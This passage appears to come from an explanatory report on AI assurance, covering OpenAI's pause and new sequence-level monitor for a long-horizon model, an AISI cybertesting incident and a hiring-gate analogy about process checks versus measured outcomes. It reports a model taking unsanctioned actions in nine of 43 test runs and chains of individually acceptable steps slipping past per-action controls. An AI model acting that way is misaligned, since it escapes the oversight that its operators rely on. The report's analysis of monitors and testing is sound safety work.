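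OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access. Its controls had checked one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI built new tests from the observed failures and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause it. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, so it restored limited access. Because the set was small and OpenAI published no catch rate, outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

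UK AISI also tightened its own tests after the cybersecurity incident described earlier. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

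In the hiring round where the manager invited 20 people too early, the gate and the recruiters both met the specification. The employer should therefore add a requirement that no invitations go out until every withheld interview in the round has a score. It can test the new rule on past rounds by counting how many applicants would have got an invitation under it, and it should contact those for whom a place is still open. Under the new rule, one slow recruiter can delay the whole round, which is another reason not to let the manager control the gate's threshold.

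### Does assurance turn into paperwork?

Critics say that assurance rewards companies for producing documents. This worry is reasonable, because four fifths of the activities that Buscemi and colleagues list are process checks, and the framework scores measure written commitments. A provider could have an excellent file on the gate while the hiring manager keeps inviting people too early.

A company can tie its evidence to outcomes by predicting them, because a prediction, unlike a policy document, can turn out to be wrong. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered predictions of how often the model would show 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, and later compared them with real use. It also made predictions retroactively for several other releases. Across all the releases, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of roughly ten. OpenAI graded its own predictions,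 and outsiders without its private data would find them harder to check.

The interview provider could commit itself in the same way: "If recruiters check 500 released interviews at random this year, they will find no more than five seriously faulty transcripts." Someone outside the hiring team should draw the sample, and the contract should specify what happens if recruiters find more than five, such as a pause in scoring until the provider has found the cause.

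This reply works only for harms that are frequent enough to count and tolerable enough to wait for. Nobody should test a control against a catastrophe by waiting to see if one happens, so assurance for such risks has to rely more on evidence about design and procedure, and on deliberate attempts to make the control fail. But faulty transcripts are common, and the employer has the recordings, so it has little excuse for relying on documents alone.
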